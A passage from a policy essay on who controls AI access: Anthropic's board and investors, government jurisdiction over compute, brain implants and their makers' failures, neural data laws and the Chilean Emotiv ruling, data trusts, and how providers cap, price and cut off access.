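Even Anthropic's founders don't choose most of its seven directors. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the general vote elects three and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trustees appoint their own successors and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. But on Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders' special share disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

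*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, and that neither has a general vote. Both also supply Anthropic's compute, and suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, such as rights over what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, Amazon could probably influence Anthropic more through its data centers than through its stock.

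"The owners of capital" is too broad a name for the people in charge. Two of Anthropic's largest shareholders have less formal say over it than a co-founder who has given away nearly everything. Investors can still spend their gains on politics, which is a different route to power. A user who bought Anthropic's stock would gain a share of its profits but hardly any influence over what its models do.

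### States

Governments own little of this hardware. National projects backed by non-US governments made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of those chips. The 5% figure for China also refers to companies, not the state.

Governments have authority over the owners. They can tax a data center, order it to close, or forbid a sale. US export controls, for example, led to a pause in Nvidia's official sales to China, and Huawei overtook it there as the main source of new computing power.

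This authority depends largely on where the chips are. A government can send inspectors to a building on its territory even if the owner is foreign. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. So the US government has jurisdiction over most of the world's AI hardware, though it owns very little of it.

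Courts can limit what the US government does. The Department of War imposed a supply-chain designation on Anthropic, and in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic won because a judge was willing to rule against the government, and owning chips played no part in the result.

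## What a brain implant adds and what it depends on

Someone who uses AI through a brain implant depends on the same data centers and models as any other user, and also on the company that makes the implant.

### The path of a request

Suppose a paralyzed woman with a Neuralink implant wants an AI model to compare two apartment leases. She imagines moving her hand, and neurons fire in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on flexible threads pick up the signals. The threads run to a quarter-sized device in her skull, where a chip turns the signals into numbers and sends them by radio to her phone or computer. Software called a decoder estimates which movement she imagined and moves the cursor. She writes her request by selecting letters on the screen.

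From there on, like any other user, she has her request sent to a data center and reads the comparison as text on the screen. Neuralink's current product records movement signals, according to the investment research firm Contrary Research, but it doesn't put answers into the brain.

| Part | Who owns it | Who can update it | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes and implant | Usually the patient after a sale; in a trial, it depends on the consent form | The maker, though new hardware means surgery | She loses the link |
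| Radio link | Split between the implant and her computer | The maker | She loses the link, even if the electrodes still work |
| Phone or computer | The user | The operating system's developer | She can buy another if the maker's app runs on it |
| Decoder | The maker | The maker | The cursor becomes erratic or stops |
| Remote model | The developer | The developer | She can try a rival's model |
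| Data center | Usually a cloud company | The cloud company | The model goes offline unless it also runs elsewhere |
| Internet connection and screen | Her internet provider and the user | Each for its own part | She can replace either |

She can replace the parts that every computer user has, but not the parts that come with the implant, because another company's decoder can't use her signals unless Neuralink lets it connect.

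The decoder needs regular recalibration because brain signals change from day to day. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) reported in October that Neuralink had trained a general model of brain signals on recordings from its trial participants, who had used their implants for more than 50,000 hours. For some of them, calibration time fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Neuralink also plans an API for the motor cortex, a standard way for other software to connect to it. Users would have more choice of software, but Neuralink would set the terms. Its rival Synchron, whose implant sits in a blood vessel, is building a similar model with Nvidia, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*. In both cases, users' brain activity helps build a model that the company owns, and what users can do about that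 depends on neural data law.

A maker's control over updates can also help the user. Only 10 to 15% of the electrodes in Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, kept working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's engineers made up for much of the loss by changing the software. Without their changes, his implant would have worked far worse, and only another operation could have improved it.

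In the earlier bargaining example, an implant that raised the joint output from 100 to 200 raised the user's share from 55 to 105. That assumed she could use the implant as she liked. If a separate maker can switch it off, the three parties split the extra 100 equally, which leaves her with 88.3, the compute owner with 78.3 and the maker with 33.3. She still gains from the implant, but by 33.3 instead of 50, because she now needs the maker's cooperation too.

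### What implants can do today

Neuralink had 21 participants in January, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by late November. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has now let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant itself. Participants use the implant to control computers, phones and robotic arms, and one has fed himself with a robot.

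Makers compare their devices in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In a common test, the player clicks on a highlighted square in a grid. A correct click on a 30-by-30 grid picks out one of 900 squares, which conveys almost 10 bits, so one correct click per second scores about 10 bits per second. Jin reports that Neuralink's record is 11.32, while able-bodied people with a mouse usually reach 8 to 10. In 2017, the best participant in a Stanford study scored 3.7. The record has roughly tripled since then so far, although Musk predicted in 2024 that it would soon rise by orders of magnitude.

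A high score in this game doesn't mean a person can write quickly. In a recent trial of a typing implant, the faster of two participants wrote 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Many people type faster than that on a phone.

Speech implants may matter more to the people who need them. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave him an implant that turns his attempts to speak into words. He used it on his own for two years with 99% accuracy, and it lets him work full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). The implant greatly increased what he can do without improving his thinking.

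Synchron had implanted ten people in its early trials by 2025. Its approach avoids open brain surgery but gives a much weaker signal. Another rival, Paradromics, makes the most striking speed claim, more than 200 bits per second. Its *Think Fast* explains that the company measured this in sheep, by playing them sequences of tones and working out which tones they had heard from activity in the hearing area of the brain. This is a reasonable test of the hardware, but the sheep weren't trying to communicate.

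No trial has shown that an implant improves reasoning or memory in healthy people. The nearest evidence comes from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated such patients' brains when recordings suggested they were about to fail to memorize a word, and recall improved by about 15%. That is a modest gain on word lists, in people whose illness often affects memory. Neuralink plans to explore enhancement once the technology matures, according to Contrary Research.

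Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. When it announced its funding in January, it said it would develop ways to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound. OpenAI invested in the company and agreed to work with it on AI models for the research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that a smaller company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound and without surgery, but will license its chips from another company.

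If Merge Labs succeeds, OpenAI could have a stake in both the interface and the model behind it. This could benefit users. In the bargaining example, the user ends up with 105 if one owner has both the implant and the compute, and 88.3 if they have separate owners. But the example includes only one model. Where several developers compete, an interface that works best, or only, with one developer's model would take away the user's easiest way to switch.

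### Whether a faster link would improve thinking

Musk's case for implants is that fingers are too slow to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the mind itself is slow. They estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

The simplest example is an expert typist, who writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

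To test whether a typist's fingers hold back a faster mind, Zheng and Meister look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube first and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so taking one in means absorbing about 65 bits. In a recent record, this took about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second, and hand speed did not limit that rate. Solvers tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that movement is not the bottleneck.

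Zheng and Meister's survey lists speech at 39 bits per second and reading at 28 to 45, so their figure of 10 is best read as a rough order of magnitude. They still predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through his electrodes, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

A faster link saves only the time people spend on input and output. If a lawyer thinks about a problem for an hour and types for five minutes, an infinitely fast link cuts the job from 65 minutes to 60.

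One enthusiast's forecast is surprisingly close to Zheng and Meister's estimate. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) imagines a morning in 2027 with a headband from Conduit, a company that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. Bashkansky looks at a chart, a paragraph and some equations for ten seconds each, and Conduit's model turns each vague reaction into written instructions for AI agents, about 60 to 120 characters long. At one bit per character, that is 6 to 12 bits per second. The headband would save typing, but the person would give the AI about the same amount of direction.

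Critics of the estimate mostly dispute what it covers. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the nervous system. This is a good reason to want fast implants for robotic limbs, but it gives less support to the merge argument, since telling an AI what one wants is deliberate.

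Musk's position would be stronger if people had a rich inner stream of thought that their bodies couldn't express. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that this is still an open question, because all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies. But Jiang doubts that reading more of the brain would yield much more meaning. A decoder might detect a word that someone considered and rejected, or an emotion they would rather keep private. None of this counts as communication until the person chooses and confirms it, which takes time. Bashkansky's imagined headband saves that time by sending instructions automatically, and Conduit's model fills the gaps with predictions of what the wearer would say. The owner of the decoder then has some influence over what the user appears to have asked for.

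*Leverage Laws* (2026) partly supports Musk. It treats the rate at which people can give instructions as a real limit on their work with AI agents, and puts the natural ceiling at about 20 bits per second, the rate of speech. Voice-to-text is already close to that. To go beyond it, people would need either a new channel, such as a neural interface, or a way to pack more meaning into each word, which agents that act on short requests already allow to some extent.

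Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in fast implants, defends them on two grounds in his reply, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Reading a slow signal can still take a lot of data, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read a license plate of a few characters. People also want to see and move for themselves, which a spoken description or a robot helper can't replace. Both points seem right. But Angle largely accepts that thought is slow, and says this seems to upend stories of transcendence through brain interfaces. His doubt that a faster link would free the mind weakens the bandwidth premise of the merge argument, especially because his company competes with Neuralink.

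### When the maker stops

Implant makers are small compared with AI companies. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists $4.32 billion in financing for 31 of them, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink. Anthropic would spend that $4.32 billion in about six weeks under its two agreements with SpaceX, at full delivery. Companies of this size can run out of money while people still have their devices implanted, and this has happened several times.

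Second Sight, a California company, made retinal implants for blind people. A camera on the user's glasses sent images to a processor worn on the belt, which passed signals to electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people had received one when the company dropped the product in 2019. It laid off most of its staff the next year. When Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, broke his processor, the electrodes in his eye became useless. The company couldn't help him, so he had to look for a replacement himself. Second Sight later merged with a drug-delivery company. Zheng and Meister note that the main makers of such retinal implants have all gone out of business and that every recipient remained legally blind, though some valued the little vision they got.

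Autonomic Technologies made an implant for cluster headaches, which cause some of the worst pain known. It sits behind the cheekbone and stimulates a bundle of nerves when the user holds a remote control against their face. More than 700 people had one when the company closed in 2019. Markus Möllmann-Bohle, a German user, has kept his remote working by repairing it himself, but he is an electrical engineer. Another company later bought the technology.

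NeuroVista gave 15 Australians with epilepsy an experimental implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. It worked so well for Rita Leggett that she came to regard it as part of herself. When the company ran out of money, it wanted the devices removed. Leggett and her husband offered to mortgage their house to buy her implant, but they were unsuccessful, and she was the last participant to give up the device. Although she could have refused the surgery, she had no way to make anyone maintain the implant.

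These users had few remedies. A claim against a company without money is worth little, especially if secured lenders are paid first. The FDA requires makers to report injuries, but not to stay in business or keep spare parts. Sponsors can normally end a trial early, and they usually warn participants about this in the consent form. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, sponsors should plan ahead for participants who still need a treatment when the trial ends, but it has no legal force of its own.

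In 2024, Michael Okun and colleagues proposed a definition of device abandonment in *JAMA Network Open* that includes a company's failure to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's labeled lifetime. Other proposals would make companies buy insurance or pay into a fund for repairs and removals. Still others would make them deposit their software and designs with a third party that releases them if the company closes, or use standard parts that a competitor could supply. A fund seems most useful for people who want their device removed. People who want to keep theirs also need the software and someone who can make the parts. None of these measures would help if a developer withdrew a remote model that the implant relied on.

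### An implant that runs on the user's own hardware

The best answer to these problems would be an implant that sends its signals to a computer the user owns, which would run both the decoder and the AI model. No company could then close the user's account or change the model without their consent.

The decoder is the easier half. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes one trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans. It has about 350 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest language models, so an ordinary laptop could probably run it. It still needs tuning for each user, and afterward it performs poorly in situations that the tuning didn't cover. Neuralink has 25 times as many hours, though not all hours are equally useful, and it can keep collecting more. A user who switches from an implant maker's decoder to an open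 one may therefore get worse cursor control.

She could use an open-weight AI model that fits on her hardware. It would be weaker than the best remote models, but even as a fallback it would strengthen her position with a provider, as in the bargaining example.

A person with a brain implant would need a surgeon, replacement parts and, if electrodes fail, perhaps a new implant. Vance writes that Arbaugh's implant, as the first, was bound to be the worst Neuralink would ever make. Nobody can upgrade an implant by downloading a file. Regulators generally treat the decoder as part of the medical device, so a maker can't simply let users install whatever they like.

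This design would make her much more independent, but mostly because she would own the computer and a copy of the model. A healthy person could own both and use them with a keyboard, at about the same speed and without surgery. The design matters more for the woman with the two leases, because if her implant maker's decoder stops working, she can't use her computer or any model that runs on it.

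## What neural data laws let an implant user control

A person who links her brain to an AI model gets the chips, the weights and usually the decoder from somebody else, but the recordings of her nervous system start with her. Politicians who write laws about this neural data often talk about ownership. Daniel Zolnikov, the state senator who sponsored Montana's law, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that he wanted a hard line establishing that "you own this completely". Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, said that "your data should belong to you" when he signed a privacy law in September (Delaware News, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses*, 2026).

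Most of these laws give an implant user specific claims against whoever holds her data, such as a claim to see it or have it erased, but none gives her an owner's residual control over it.

### What the laws cover

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Colorado passed the first US state law on neural data in 2024, and California followed within months, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Connecticut and Montana joined in 2025, and Vermont and Delaware in 2026. Most of the states added neural data to the "sensitive" categories in a general privacy law, but Montana added it to a genetic privacy law. The table's entries for the four older state laws draw on Spivack and Victory's chart in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (2025).

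| Place and starting date | What counts as neural data | Who has to comply | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, October 2021 | Brain activity and the information that comes from it | The legislature, which must protect both by law | Ask a court for protection |
| Colorado, August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | Organizations with data on more than 100,000 people a year, or 25,000 if they profit from selling it | Refuse consent, see and delete data, opt out of sale |
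| California, January 2025 | Measurements of either system, but not inferences from other data | Businesses with over $25 million in revenue, data on 100,000 residents or households, or half their revenue from selling data | See, correct and delete data, opt out of sale, limit some uses |
| Montana, October 2025 | Measurements of either system, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Firms that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data | Refuse consent to collection, transfer or sale, see and delete data |
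| Vermont, May 2026 | No definition | Nobody in particular | Point to a declared right to mental and neural privacy |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Most businesses that handle any sensitive data | Refuse consent, see and delete data, get a portable copy, opt out of sale |
| Delaware, January 2027 | One kind of sensitive data | Businesses with data on 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if over 20% of revenue comes from selling data | Refuse consent, see and delete data, block most sales |

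The conditions attached to the definitions matter more than the definitions themselves. Colorado protects neural data as a kind of "biological data", which means data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. Companies don't normally use neural data to identify people, so the law may cover few cases (Victory, *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, 2025). A court could read it more broadly, since the law also states without qualification that biological data includes neural data (Colorado General Assembly, *House Bill 24-1058*, 2024).

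In California, the extra protection for sensitive data applies only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about a consumer. An implant's decoder infers where the user wants to move a cursor, which is probably not a characteristic. The user would still have the ordinary rights to see her data, delete it and opt out of its sale.

Montana has the strictest consent rules of the older laws, but they may not apply to implant makers. The legislature added neural data to the state's genetic privacy law without changing which companies must obey it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) concludes that many companies that handle neural data remain outside the law. Victory suspects that this was an oversight.

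Neuralink also has far too few participants to meet the size thresholds in Colorado and Delaware, unless it holds other data on a great many residents. Connecticut sets no minimum for companies that handle sensitive data, but the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) exempts universities, nonprofits, and health records under the federal privacy law HIPAA. It also exempts identifiable data from research on human subjects, a group that includes everyone who has a Neuralink implant today.

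Legislators mainly had headsets and other consumer devices in mind. Colorado's lawmakers noted that medical rules usually cover implants already, while consumer devices "operate without regulation or data protection standards". But HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, not to every device maker, and it gives patients no general right to have records erased. The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) lets a company running a clinical trial avoid the duties to show and delete data if the participant signs a form, which must warn that they will have "no right to access, inspect, or require the destruction" of their neural data.

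Vermont's law, the General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), does little more than recognize rights to freedom of thought and to protection from unauthorized changes to "mental functions critical to personality". It doesn't define its terms or provide a remedy for violations, though an advisory council is due to propose definitions by January 2027. An earlier version would have let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026).

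The federal MIND Act would mainly order the Federal Trade Commission to study how to protect neural data. Congress had not acted on it by April, according to The Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States as Consumer Brain-Reading Devices* (2026). UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and full transparency, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity.

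Some advocates want more than privacy. *Cognitive frontiers* lists a proposed right to fair access to mental augmentation, which would support the merge argument's assumption that everyone who wants a link can have one. None of the laws in the table grants this right. Vermont's comes closest, with a right to nondiscrimination in how people develop and apply neurotechnology.

### The Emotiv case

Guido Girardi championed Chile's amendment as a senator and then became the first to use it against a company. He bought an Insight, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity, online from Emotiv, a San Francisco company, and received it on March 21, 2022. He accepted Emotiv's terms when he created a cloud account and again when he installed the software. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, but he could not export them because he had chosen the free license, and only the paid one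 allowed exports.

Girardi asked the courts to make Emotiv erase his data, change its privacy policy for Chilean users, and stop selling the headset in Chile until it did. He argued that his brain data might be hacked, resold or traced back to him, and that Emotiv kept such data for research even after a user closed the account. Emotiv answered that these risks were hypothetical and that he had expressly consented. It said he could have withdrawn his consent at any time but had never asked to. It also argued that its research data was anonymous, which under Chilean law made it statistical data that anyone could use freely.

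A lower court ruled against Girardi in May 2023, but the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed that decision on August 9. It held that Emotiv needed specific consent, with the purpose stated, before using the recordings for research, even if it later anonymized them. The company could not treat a customer's acceptance of its general terms as implied consent to research. The court also held that the authorities should examine technology this new before anyone sells it. The health authority had reported that the headset needed no permit, but customs could find no certificate for it.

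The court ordered Emotiv to erase everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset, as he had asked, and told the health and customs authorities to review the product. It didn't order a new privacy policy or a halt to sales. Girardi had also invoked the constitution's guarantee of property, but the court found violations only of his privacy and his physical and psychological integrity, so the best-known victory for neural rights was not based on ownership. Girardi hadn't asked for a copy of his recordings, and the court didn't order Emotiv to give him one.

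The ruling binds Emotiv in one man's case. A bill that would turn the amendment into working rules has stalled, according to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*. The most concrete part of the court's reasoning came from an ordinary law on scientific research. This supports the critics described in *Neurorights*, who doubt that new rights are needed. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, think the court could also have treated the recordings as sensitive data under existing law. They still favor new rights, because data law covers isolated pieces of data but not what someone can infer from them.

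### One implant user's rights

Suppose Neuralink's implant goes on sale and the paralyzed woman who compared two leases buys one in Connecticut. If no medical exemption applies, she would have about as many data rights as any implant user in the United States.

The implant user could ask to see her data. The maker would have to show her its recordings and any inferences about her it had drawn from them, unless this would reveal a trade secret. It would have 45 days to answer, or 90 if the request was complex, and one answer a year would be free.

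She could also take a copy to another company, in a format it could use if that was technically feasible. This would help somewhat, because she could use her old recordings to tune an open decoder. But her signals keep changing, so a yearly copy would soon be out of date. To switch decoders, she needs the live signal from her implant, and a right to copies of stored data doesn't clearly include that.

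A user could have her stored recordings deleted, but probably not what the maker has learned from them. Connecticut's act covers personal data that the user provided or that the company obtained about her, but it doesn't specifically address trained models. A model's weights don't contain her recordings as a separate, removable file. The surest way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them, which a maker is unlikely to do for one customer unless a regulator requires it. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum destroy models built with users' pictures. The order penalized the company for deceiving users and did not give each user a right to have models destroyed.

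The implant user's claim to the decoder is weaker still. She could argue that the settings tuned to her brain are inferences about her, so the maker has to hand them over. The maker would probably reply that the settings are a trade secret. Even if she won, they would be of little use without the model they adjust.

The user can forbid the maker to process her signals, but nothing in the act would stop the maker from ending the service. Her strongest right is to withdraw her consent altogether, but if she does, the decoder has to stop and she loses the cursor control she bought the implant for.

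If the maker failed, as several have, her recordings could outlast the service. Connecticut doesn't count the transfer of data to another company in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale, so the rule requiring her consent to a sale wouldn't apply. The new holder would still have to obey the privacy act, but it wouldn't have to run her decoder.

The act might not cover the tax lawyer with the implant, because it doesn't treat people as consumers when they deal with a company only as employees. If her firm bought the implant for her work, her rights could depend on the firm's contract. In both cases, only the attorney general can enforce the act, whereas Girardi could take Emotiv to court himself.

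### Whether owning the data would help

The best argument for property rights is that nobody can list every use of neural data in advance. A privacy law restricts the uses that legislators thought of, and the company decides about the rest. If the user owned her recordings and licensed them to the maker, residual control would move from the company to her, because any use that the license didn't mention would need her agreement. She could ask for a fee or a share of what a decoder earns. If the maker went bankrupt, its creditors could sell only the rights it had under the license.

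If users owned their neural data, they could sell it, and an implant maker could require every customer to sign over her recordings as a condition of using the device, much as Girardi had to accept Emotiv's terms. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues describe those terms as a contract of adhesion, which a customer can accept or refuse but not negotiate. A patient who can't use a computer any other way will probably sign. Under Colorado's current rules, a person who withdraws consent can make a company delete or permanently anonymize her sensitive data. Someone who had sold her data outright would not have that right, so ordinary property rights could leave her with less control than she has now.

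An implant user would also have trouble setting a price for her neural data. Colorado's lawmakers found that people who agree to share such data are unlikely to know how much they are sharing or what companies will be able to decode from it later. Legislators could bar her from selling her rights to the data, or let her license it only for limited periods. Either rule would protect her better, but her control would then look more like a privacy right than a property right.

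A second objection, that one person's data is worth little, applies much less to the first implant users than to someone who adds a few pages to a language model's training text. Neuralink's 50,000 hours of use average roughly 1,700 hours per participant, so one person may have produced nearly as much data as went into the whole open decoder. Each user's share of the data will shrink as more people get implants.

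The objection about inferences is harder to answer. When the woman asks an AI model about her leases, the model's developer receives text. In Connecticut, that text might count as neural data because it came from measuring her brain, whereas the same words typed on a keyboard would not. The developer can't tell the difference and has no reason to care. If it wants to train a model to do a tax lawyer's job, her questions, corrections and finished documents are probably far more useful than her brain signals. A property right in neural data would not cover most of the records that could help a company replace her, which is the danger Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe.

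Legislators disagree about how far to extend the definition. Victory notes that heart rate, breathing and speech can reveal an emotional state as well as a brain recording can. Delaware's law partly addresses this by treating inferences from other data as sensitive when they reveal a sensitive category, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) explains. The Neurorights Foundation, which helped bring about several of the state laws, advises against broader definitions. Its *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) argues that other sensor data is much less sensitive and that including it would lead more companies to oppose the bills. A narrow definition may help a bill pass, but it leaves out most of what an AI provider learns about its users.

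### Data trusts and collective bargaining

The usual response to the low value of one person's data is to pool it with other people's. In a data trust, many people let a trustee manage their data rights, and the trustee must act in their interest. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed such trusts in 2019. A trustee could read the contracts that individuals don't read, and could refuse them on everyone's behalf.

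The Shapley value shows when this would matter. Suppose a maker can build a general decoder with recordings from any k of its n users, that the decoder is worth 100, and that neither side can produce anything without the other. If the users bargain one by one, they and the maker split the 100 as follows:

maker's share = 100 × (n − k + 1)/(n + 1)

If the maker needs ten users and has 30, it gets 67.7 and each user gets 1.1. If it has 3,000 users, it gets 99.7 and all the users together get 0.3. A trust that represented every user would get 50 in both cases. Users would therefore gain most from pooling once implants are common, but getting everyone to join would also be hardest then. With 3,000 users, any ten who stayed out could supply all the data the maker needs.

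The example also works only if users still have data to withhold. A trust formed today could not easily take back data that Neuralink's participants have already produced, though it could bargain over future recordings. Connecticut's law would also limit the trust. It lets a user appoint an agent to opt out of data sales, targeted advertising and some automated decisions, but not to request, move or delete her data, so the trust's members would have to send those requests themselves.

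A trust would most need a rule that separates consent to the service from consent to training. Few paralyzed people will refuse to let the maker train on their signals if refusing means giving up their cursors. Users who could keep the service would risk much less by threatening to withhold their recordings from the next model. The Chilean court required something close to this when it held that accepting a product's terms doesn't amount to consent to research. Montana's law requires separate consent for uses beyond a product's primary purpose, though the clause refers to genetic tests.

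Even then, a trust that withheld recordings to get better terms would also harm other patients by delaying improvements for the next people to get implants. Neuralink's general model of brain signals could shorten calibration only because it was built using participants' recordings.

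## How access to AI is limited, priced and withdrawn

Neural data laws limit what a company can do with a user's recordings, but the company can still decide whether to serve that user, how much service to provide and what to charge. An AI provider can enforce these decisions easily because every request goes through its software before reaching a chip. The provider can forbid some uses in its terms of service, close accounts, cap usage, charge more for better service, block a region, retire a model or decline to release one.

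### Individuals

In late March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Demand had outgrown the company's compute, and Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their limits faster during peak hours. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* lists the peak hours as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, which is afternoon in London and night in Singapore. Some people rearranged their workdays around the peak hours.

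Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, told Scientific American that flat monthly fees work badly for AI. A heavy user of an ordinary internet service costs the company little more than a light user, but ten times as much AI use costs roughly ten times as much. A provider can therefore charge by use or set a cap. Heim thought the companies preferred caps at the time, so that everyone got some service.

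AI companies both limit use and charge more for greater access. In April, OpenAI set daily limits for subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and introduced a $100-a-month plan for heavier users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. In Zuckerberg's example, a landlord could pay for the faster mode and get the lawyer's work back sooner than the tenant.

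Other limits are harder to notice. By default, ChatGPT selects the model that answers a question, and Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level of its coding tool. A subscriber may get a weaker answer without knowing that a stronger one was available.

Anthropic also stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw, another developer's agent software, on their flat-rate plans. Subscribers could still use it by paying per token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. "Capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully," said Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, in Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits*. The restriction closely resembles the platform veto over agents that Zhang and Xu model.

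OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The app and website would close on April 26 and the version for software developers in September.

Users can sometimes persuade a provider to restore a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, paying subscribers protested and got it back within days, but OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

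### Companies

A business that builds its product on someone else's model has more to lose than a subscriber, especially if it competes with the provider. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with a few days' notice. In August it revoked OpenAI's access, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Most customers, unlike OpenAI, have no models of their own to fall back on. As AI companies start selling more kinds of software, more of their customers will also be their competitors.

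Providers also decide which organizations get a model's full abilities. From April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model to only about 150 organizations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It limited access because the model was good at finding security flaws, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) explains. In June, Anthropic released a version with added safeguards to everyone as Fable 5.

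The Fable and Mythos product lines still share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organizations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. At the end of November, Anthropic opened Mythos to verified security teams in the US public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Vetting customers is a sensible precaution given what the model can do, but it means that what they can do with the same weights depends on Anthropic's opinion of them.

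The largest cut-off so far began on June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

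A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 trusted US companies and institutions regain access to Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). Customers lost the best tool for a while but could keep working with Anthropic's other models. Still, the government had cut off a model for everyone who used it, in the United States and abroad, with a single letter to one company. A government can do this only because the model runs in a few places that one company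 controls.

### Countries

AI providers exclude some countries. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have barred companies whose majority owners are based in China, wherever the companies operate. Governments can also deny countries access to AI hardware.

US export rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centers. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule in November to stop this, and it took effect on the 19th.

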